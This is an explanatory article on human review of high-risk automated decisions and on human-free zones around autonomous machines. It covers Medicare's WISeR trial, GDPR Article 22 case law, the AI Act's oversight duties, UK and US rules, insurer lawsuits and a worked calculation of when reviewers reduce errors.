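# Human review of high-risk automated decisions, and human-free zones around autonomous machines

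## What do human review and human-free zones do?

Human review and human-free zones are two safeguards against harm from automated systems. In human review, a person checks a computer system's output and can change it, so the safeguard depends on that person's judgment. Banks, insurers, welfare agencies, employers and hospitals use review when software helps them make decisions about people. A human-free zone is an area that people may not enter while an autonomous machine is working there. Factories, warehouses, mines and farms use these zones around machines that move by themselves, such as robot arms, driverless trucks and tractors.

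### A refused claim and a fenced robot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older and disabled people, began a six-year trial in six states. The trial, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers a short list of procedures, including steroid injections into the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors can ask for approval before one of these procedures; otherwise the claim goes through review before Medicare pays. Private technology companies use AI to help handle the requests. Their software may approve a request, but under the rules in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. In the simplest case, the clinician sees the patient's file and the software's finding on a screen, then either confirms the refusal or approves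 the procedure.

The software's finding is an *automated decision*, meaning a decision about a person, or an action, that a computer system makes or largely determines through its score or recommendation. The definition includes recommendations because people often follow them. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for EU institutions. An automated decision does not require AI; a fixed rule in a benefits program can also make one.

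A *high-risk decision* is one where an error can seriously harm someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights. (The EU's AI Act has a similarly named legal category with its own list of uses.) Wrongly refusing treatment can cause such harm, and so can wrongly approving it, since a needless implant can injure the patient. The clinician is the *reviewer*, the person who checks an automated output and can change it. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the output.

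Suppose a robot arm welds car doors inside a steel fence, and the floor inside the fence is a human-free zone. The fence's only gate has an *interlock*, a device that stops a machine, or keeps it stopped, while a gate or guard is open. When a technician opens the gate, a switch breaks a circuit, the motors lose power, the brakes close and the arm stops. Shutting the gate does not restart the arm. Someone first has to check that the zone is empty and then press a reset button outside the fence.

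Human review can prevent harm only when the system's output is wrong. A human-free zone has to protect people from correct movements as much as from faulty ones, because even a perfectly placed weld would injure a technician standing in the robot arm's path. The zone does this without anyone judging whether the arm's next movement is a good one.

### Four positions for a person

"Human review" covers arrangements that differ in when the person acts. The WISeR clinician is a *human in the loop*, at least for refusals, because a refusal takes effect only after a person has approved it. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and can prevent harm only by stopping it in time. Operators who supervise driverless vehicles from a control room are on the loop. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, a worker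 who assembles parts alongside a robot and has a stop button within reach.

Patients and doctors can appeal a denied WISeR claim, and whoever hears the appeal may learn things from them that were not in the original file. But appeals cover only the cases that someone contests, and by then the refusal has already had its effect. CMS also audits its contractors' decisions. Poor results reduce a contractor's pay and can end its part in the trial. An audit of a sample usually comes too late to help the patients in it, but it can reveal a pattern that no single file shows, such as a higher refusal rate for one group.

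*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes *real-time* oversight, which corrects single outputs, from *systemic* oversight, which works over longer periods and changes the system itself. For example, a radiologist does real-time oversight by correcting one patient's AI-generated report, while a developer does systemic oversight by retraining the model after seeing its accuracy drift over many reports. The paper adds a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces regulations and contracts, and notes that one person may fill several of these roles.

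Human review varies in how much the person's answer can change, as well as in when they give it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models the person and machine together as a program that pauses at certain points for the person to answer a question. A question counts as real only if different answers leave different sets of outcomes open, and the power to halt the program does not count. If the program has no real questions, the person can only let it run or stop it, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. If it has exactly one, at the very end, the person's answer is the output (endpoint action). If it has more, the person and program work in turns (involved interaction). A route planner involves trivial monitoring if it shows the driver one route to accept or reject, endpoint action if it offers several routes to choose from, and involved interaction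 if the driver sets the departure time and the stops along the way and it recalculates after each answer.

A reviewer's powers, rather than their job title, determine their role. A claims officer who can change a refusal into an approval performs an endpoint action, while one who can only withhold the refusal, leaving the patient waiting, is a trivial monitor, however senior.

### What review needs

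For review to prevent harm, the reviewer must notice the error, know a better answer, have the authority to impose it, and act in time. All four must happen in the same case, so their success rates multiply. In a hypothetical example, if a reviewer notices 70 percent of wrong refusals and each remaining step succeeds 90 percent of the time, review prevents about 51 percent of them (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

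Michigan's unemployment agency used a system named MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, charged them, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93 percent of these fully automated accusations wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap is only a rough indication of what the reviewers contributed.

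Gaube and colleagues divide noticing into three questions: is the relevant information available, does the person detect it, and does the person interpret it correctly? A claims clinician can't detect information in a referral letter that the screen leaves out, and may not detect it if the letter is on page 40 of the file.

Knowing a better answer than the software's is hard, because organisations tend to automate tasks that they expect software to do well. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of an imaginary hospital program, DocBot, that diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly, while doctors manage 80 percent. It is unclear how often those doctors could tell DocBot's mistakes from its correct diagnoses. They might still help if they have information that the program lacks. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption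 that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions has good reason to adjust the estimate, even if the program is generally better at estimating risk.

Reviewers can lack authority in practice even when the rules grant it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the formal power to change the category. EDPS reports that local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A review that exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome is a *nominal review*. The law has separate tests for what counts as real review.

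Human review can come too late to prevent harm, as when police arrest a suspect whom a system has picked out and release him after a person checks the match. Waiting for a decision can also do harm. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that in February 2026 CMS told the WISeR contractor for New Jersey that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Some were 23 days old, and the limit was three days. The company said it had since resolved most of the causes.

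Sterz and colleagues list slightly different requirements. The reviewer needs *causal power* (the person can make a difference), *epistemic access* (the person knows enough about the situation), *self-control* and *fitting intentions*. The first two roughly match the four needs above. The other two concern the reviewer's state of mind. Self-control means being able to keep paying attention and carry a decision through, and fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. In EDPS's account, Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to reclaim overpayments, failed on intentions. Staff could in theory have overridden its debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many sent the notices out without proper review.

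WISeR's payment rules create a version of this problem. The contractors earn a percentage of the savings that follow from their reviews, which gives them a reason to refuse. To counter this, CMS penalizes inaccurate refusals and pays nothing for a refusal that a patient later overturns on appeal.

### What a zone needs

A zone needs a boundary, a way to detect entry, and a machine that stops soon enough. In the robot cell, these are the fence, the gate switch and the brakes. Elsewhere, the boundary may be a painted line or a set of map coordinates, with a light beam or laser scanner to detect anyone who crosses it. Safety then depends much more on detection, because a painted line does not physically stop anyone.

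Whether a machine stops soon enough depends on its distance from the person as well as on its brakes. The *separation distance* is how far away the system must detect a person for the machine to stop before the two can reach each other. A loaded truck needs a much longer separation distance than a small robot arm.

All three needs must also be met at once. If the gate switch has failed, a good fence and good brakes won't protect someone who walks through the gate. But none of the three requires anyone to judge the machine's output. The switch stops the arm whether a technician has come to clear a jam or has wandered in by mistake, and whether or not the arm was about to hit anything. The drawback is that every entry halts production, including the harmless ones.

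Human review and human-free zones suit machines that cause harm in different ways. A fence can keep people away from a robot arm, which moves too fast and too often for a person to approve each movement. Human review is better suited to a decision such as refusing a patient's claim, because a fence can't protect the patient from the effects.

### Automation bias

Unlike a gate switch, a reviewer has to make a judgement, and the system's output affects that judgement. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to overlook what the system did not flag, despite contrary evidence.

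Automation bias takes two forms. Gaube and colleagues work through a scenario in which software searches CT scans of the head for bleeding and highlights suspect regions. If it highlights a harmless shadow and the radiologist diagnoses a bleed despite contrary evidence in the rest of the image, she makes an error of *commission* by following wrong advice. If it highlights nothing and she misses a bleed that she would have found without the software, she makes an error of *omission*. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment on the first form, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested classification from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

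Reviewers show bias when they agree with the software despite available evidence that it is wrong. Agreement alone is not a sign of bias, because a good reviewer will usually agree with software that is usually right. People also make the opposite mistake of overriding correct outputs.

The way organisations route cases can lead to a similar omission. CMS wants software to approve WISeR requests automatically wherever possible, and only refusals have to go to a clinician, so no one may review a needless operation that the software approves.

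Critics of the trial argue that a clinician's signature on a refusal is too weak a safeguard, since clinicians with heavy workloads frequently defer to the AI. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports this criticism. It also reports that the volume of the targeted procedures fell by about 20 percent in the six states, compared with others, over the first six months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing procedures were wasteful or legitimate care, so the figure does not show how many wrong refusals the clinicians caught.

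### Reasons for review other than accuracy

People also want a human involved for reasons that have little to do with error rates, such as dignity. Some legal scholars hold that letting a computer make an important decision about someone reduces that person to an object, or to a "data shadow" made of stored records. Others find this overblown. Crootof and colleagues cite Tal Zarsky, who calls the view anachronistic.

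Human review can also give people a hearing. Someone who loses a job or gets a long prison sentence may want to tell her side and receive reasons that she can accept or contest. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, although the origin of the data mattered far more to them. A reviewer can meet this need without correcting anything. For example, she might listen to a patient for half an hour and then confirm a wrong refusal of treatment. She may even make up her reasons afterwards to justify an output that she could not explain.

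Having a human involved can give people false reassurance. According to In-Mind, patients may trust DocBot's diagnoses more once a doctor approves them, even if the approval doesn't make the diagnoses more accurate.

Another reason for human review is the wish for someone to answer for the decision. The danger is that the human becomes a "moral crumple zone", a phrase Chiodo and colleagues take from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. The human absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, and the faulty system stays in use. People in that position seem to sense the problem. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had one.

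Sterz and colleagues would largely agree with them. On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. A clinician who could not have changed a refusal is then the wrong person to blame for it. Giving her more say does not make blame simple either, because Chiodo and colleagues find that involving a human at more points makes the system easier to explain but makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result.

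## What does the law count as real human review?

Some laws restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. An organisation can avoid such a law by adding a person, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much that person must do. Other laws require a human reviewer and list what the reviewer must know, consider or be able to change.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

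The article has three exceptions. A computer may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

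Human review can therefore happen at two points, with different legal effects. If someone checks a loan refusal before the bank sends it, the refusal may fall outside Article 22, because the computer no longer decides alone. A review that happens only after the applicant complains is a safeguard, and the decision still counts as fully automated. People have to ask for that later review, and a survey by the Dutch data-protection authority found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they had the right to, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

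Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a loophole. If a bank's software refuses 500 loan applications a day and the bank pays a clerk to click "confirm" on each one, the article no longer applies, even though the clerk has no effect on the decisions. The applicants lose the article's right to contest the refusal, and the bank no longer owes them the explanation of the software's logic that the GDPR attaches to automated decisions. Nominal review would then be cheaper for the bank than either openly automating the decisions or having someone actually review them.

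### A credit score can be the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. It estimates the probability that someone will repay a loan from the past behavior of a group of people with similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

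The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to court, and the German court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

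The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank would owe her one it could not give, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody has invoked their right under it.

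This closes one version of the loophole. If the score itself is the decision, a bank clerk can't make it a human one by signing the refusal afterwards. SCHUFA then needs to fit one of the three exceptions, and the German court seriously doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring provided one.

The judgment leaves a good deal open, though. As the Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary points out, the score became a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants presumably draws strongly on the score, and one that refuses 60 after reading their payslips may not, but the CJEU set no percentage to separate the two.

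It also causes a problem when the software is accurate. A loan officer who reads every file might still agree with the software's scores 97 times in 100, and her record would look the same as that of a clerk who reads nothing. To tell them apart, a court needs evidence of what each did. Dutch judges had asked for such evidence eight months earlier.

### Two Uber employees and one interview

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process Uber put forward in its defence. Software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings before confirming fraud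 or ruling it out.

The court found that Uber had decided three of the four cases solely by automated means, although on paper the process included fairly careful human review. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The messages about the closure did not specify what the drivers had done. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) summarises the court's view of the human reviews as "only a symbolic act".

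The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had held a personal interview with him before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court therefore found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

So Uber could not rely on its protocols alone. It had to show what its staff did in each case, and its failure to do so counted against it. An interview with the driver is useful evidence of real review because it gives the reviewer information that the software may lack. It is far from conclusive, since an employee can listen to the driver and then confirm whatever the software found. A court could also fail to recognize a real review if two analysts studied a file for an hour and reached their own view, but did not call the driver and left no evidence that would satisfy a judge.

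The court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold information about automated decisions. Uber then did not fully comply. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, for not being transparent enough about the dismissal of two drivers, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

The same appeal court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists what the drivers wanted explained: a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated journeys. The court had to decide whether these affected drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22, and it largely sided with the drivers. The dispute was more about how far the scores shaped a driver's work than about what Ola's staff did. A driver who gets fewer or worse journeys because of a score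 can lose income without being dismissed, and there may be no obvious moment for a reviewer to step in.

### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with the AP, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and either temporarily suspended or permanently removed drivers for low customer ratings.

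Uber disputes part of this and says it will appeal. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

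The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, according to Reuters, but companies can learn little from it about how much a reviewer must do, because the AP found that there was no reviewer. The AP's guidance is more useful. In a 2025 draft, the authority argued that human assessors need genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, PPC Land reports. In the final version, the AP also asks assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

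In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it. PPC Land still described the change as a proposal in August 2026.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved. The human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Those duties apply even when a person formally makes the final decision. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* makes this point about software that ranks job applicants or scores employees. An employer that adds a reviewer to avoid Article 22 may still have to meet the AI Act's oversight requirements.

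These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. (The EU Machinery Regulation has its own rules on supervising autonomous machines.)

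Article 14 sets out the oversight duties, described here from the version as of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14*. For a program that ranks job applicants, the *provider* is the company that develops it and the *deployer* is the employer that uses it. The provider must design the program so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Such misuse might include an employer rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications.

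Oversight must fit the program's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the program, such as a screen that shows why an applicant ranked low. It can also specify measures for the employer to carry out, such as having a recruiter read a low-ranked application before rejecting it.

The provider must then supply the program in a way that enables the overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

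- They must be able to understand what the program can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. A recruiter would need to know, for instance, that the program ranks people with career breaks unreliably.
- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The duty applies particularly to systems whose output is a recommendation to a human decision-maker.
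- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean a 70 percent chance of doing well in the job or a place above 70 percent of applicants, and a recruiter who confuses the two will misjudge people.
- They must be able to decide not to use the program in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

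The duty on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, not that they resist it. A provider could arguably satisfy it with a warning in the manual and a short training course. The requirement that overseers be able to override the system is stronger, because a recruiter can't override rejections that the program sends by itself. But it doesn't ensure that the recruiter ever uses that power.

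The last duty applies only to *remote biometric identification*, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Separate verification matters because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree.

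This is the most concrete check in the article, but it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of the technology, so the exception could remove the check where a wrong match would do the most harm.

Article 14 mostly binds providers. Under Article 26 of the Act, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. An employer who assigned an untrained temp to oversee a ranking program would fall short of Article 26 even if the program's provider had met all its own obligations.

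### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, then changed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

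The new law also defines when a computer counts as deciding alone, which the EU text leaves to the courts. It does so whenever there is "no meaningful human involvement", so the rules still cover the bank's refusals even though the clerk clicks "confirm" 500 times a day.

The UK bank has less reason to employ such a clerk, because it can usually automate its refusals lawfully. If it automates them, it must tell applicants about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Those safeguards cost money, so the bank still has some incentive to employ a nominal reviewer.

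The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, explains what makes human review "meaningful" in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Reviewers should assess the decision when their assessment can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They should be trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

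The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system doesn't count, because the designers finish their work long before any particular person applies. Typing in the data that the system evaluates doesn't count either. The law also requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which the ICO says can be hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

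In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. Uber's two risk analysts nominally had much the same role, but the Dutch court did not accept that their involvement was meaningful. The cases differ because the ICO's example takes the manager's review as given, whereas Uber had to convince a court that its analysts had reviewed the data. The ICO therefore advises organisations to keep a record of how the human took part.

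Under the ICO's draft, some automated outcomes also don't count as decisions by the system. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the till is only applying the shop's decision. An automated system makes a decision when it evaluates personal information, such as when a lettings platform analyses someone's rental history and payments to decide whether they may rent. This distinction could be hard to apply in practice. For example, if a benefits agency's system stops payments to anyone whose reported income differs from tax records by a fixed amount, it applies a rule that a person set, but it also evaluates personal information.

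The guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to publish the final text that summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a later report on online advertising, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to consider that code, so it should carry more weight than the guidance.

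### California's rules on automated decisions

The California privacy agency's regulations on *automated decision-making technology* define human involvement. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. Significant decisions are those about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care.

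The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A loan officer who understands the score, reads the rest of the file and can approve the loan would meet all three conditions. An officer who understands the score but sees nothing else probably would not.

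If nobody meets the conditions, the business must notify people before it uses the technology on them, explain its use to those who ask, and in many cases let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Like the GDPR, California's rules thus provide for human review both before and after a decision.

Earlier drafts of the Californian rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the CJEU's criterion that a lender "draws strongly" on a score. The agency dropped that wording in 2025. A bank whose loan officers read every file but nearly always follow a credit score could therefore fall outside the Californian rules, even though the same score might count as an automated decision in the EU.

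### Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Two US health insurers face lawsuits over whether the doctors they employ really reviewed refusals. The suit against Cigna, filed in a federal court in California in 2023, followed an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. It concerns PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a program that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If it isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for refusal.

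The plaintiffs allege that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the complaint, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours.

Cigna answers that PxDx is simple sorting software that matches codes and involves no AI. It says it uses the program mainly for common, inexpensive tests, and only after the patient has had them, so refusals don't keep anyone from getting care. Whether the software is AI matters little to whether a human really reviewed the claim. The timing matters more, but a patient whose claim is refused after the test may still have to pay for it.

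In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed. The insurance plans stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the judge did not accept Cigna's reading that this allowed an algorithm to decide. He based this on the wording of the plans, so an insurer whose plans are worded differently might not have the same duty.

The UnitedHealth case, filed in Minnesota in 2023, concerns patients who needed care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. They belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. A UnitedHealth subsidiary used a program, nH Predict, to estimate how long each patient would need care by comparing them with similar patients in a database. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying at around the predicted date even when the patients' doctors objected, and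 that it disciplined employees who deviated from the prediction.

UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and says its medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria. If both sides are partly right, the doctors were formally allowed to depart from the estimate but managers discouraged them from doing so, much as in some of the Polish employment offices.

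The 90 percent error rate that the complaint gives for the program is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. According to the same complaint, about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to refusals that nobody contested. It does suggest that whoever reviewed the refusals missed many wrong ones.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, since UnitedHealth's plan documents told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Like the Cigna ruling, this one addressed whether the complaint was legally sound, not whether the allegations were true.

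### What California and Arizona require of clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

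The law also bars the software from basing its output solely on data about groups of patients. An estimate based only on how long similar patients stayed in care would break this rule. Insurers must also periodically review the software's performance, use and outcomes.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer refuses a claim or a request for prior approval on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that its doctors signed in batches at 1.2 seconds a claim, which would be very hard to reconcile with these requirements.

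State laws generally can't regulate Medicare Advantage plans, so neither law would have helped the patients suing UnitedHealth. Federal rules for those plans do require a clinician with suitable expertise to review a refusal on medical grounds, and require the decision to be based on the individual patient's circumstances. Both state laws also let insurers leave approvals to the software, as the WISeR trial does.

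### How the tests compare

All the tests require the reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome. They differ more on what the reviewer must know and examine, and almost none cover how long the review should take.

| Test | Knowledge | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in the Uber ruling | Not decisive in the ruling | The driver's side of the story | Before the account closes | Staff must have influenced the outcome |
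| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits, the meaning of its output, automation bias | Whatever the overseer needs to monitor and interpret the system | No minimum | To disregard, override, reverse or stop |
| UK law, in the ICO draft | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision applies, in every case | To alter the decision |
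| California's rules on automated decisions | How to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | No minimum | To make or change the decision |
| California, SB 1120 | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | The provider's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | No minimum | Only the clinician may refuse |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director's expertise | More than another source's recommendation | Before each refusal, one case at a time | Independent medical judgment |

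None of these tests sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases a day. That is understandable, because a simple claim may take a minute and a complex one an hour. But a reviewer with too many files can't use the knowledge and authority the law gives her. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, does tell organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time.

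The tests require even less evidence that review works. Uber lost because it could not show what its staff had done, but a company could pass that test by proving that its reviewers were active, even if they were usually wrong. The records that the ICO's draft recommends have the same limit. SB 1120 requires insurers to check how well the software performs, but not how well clinicians correct it. Article 14 calls for systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and a regulator might one day read that as requiring proof, but the article specifies no test of the overseers.

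The ICO's toolkit comes closest to asking organisations to check how well their reviewers catch mistakes. In it, the ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reason for it. It also suggests they consider "mystery shopping", in which they give reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewers' input is meaningful. The EDPS has a checklist for organisations too, but both documents are guidance, not law. An insurer or a bank could therefore comply with the binding rules without finding out what share of the software's mistakes its reviewers catch.

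## Does adding a reviewer make decisions better?

A reviewer with the knowledge and authority that the law requires can still make decisions worse, because they can overturn correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the reviewer corrects its errors, and how often the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

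### The break-even point

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and suppose the machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. After review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed, e(1 − c), plus the ones she introduced, (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

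e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, which means that she corrects more decisions than she spoils.

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 decisions, and its reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors and wrongly change 2 percent of the correct decisions. If the software is wrong 5 percent of the time, it makes 500 errors. The reviewers fix 200 of them but spoil 190 of the 9,500 correct decisions, which leaves 490 errors. The bank pays for 10,000 reviews and ends up with ten fewer errors. If the software is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the same reviewers fix 80 of its 200 errors but spoil 196 correct decisions, so errors rise to 316.

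| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

These reviewers break even when the machine's error rate is about 4.8 percent, or f/(c + f). Reviewers who improved decisions when the software was poor can therefore make them worse once it improves, even if they review in the same way. To break even at an error rate of 2 percent, they would have to catch 98 percent of the errors or cut their false override rate to about 0.8 percent. The lower override rate sounds more achievable, but reviewers who override less often will probably also catch fewer errors.

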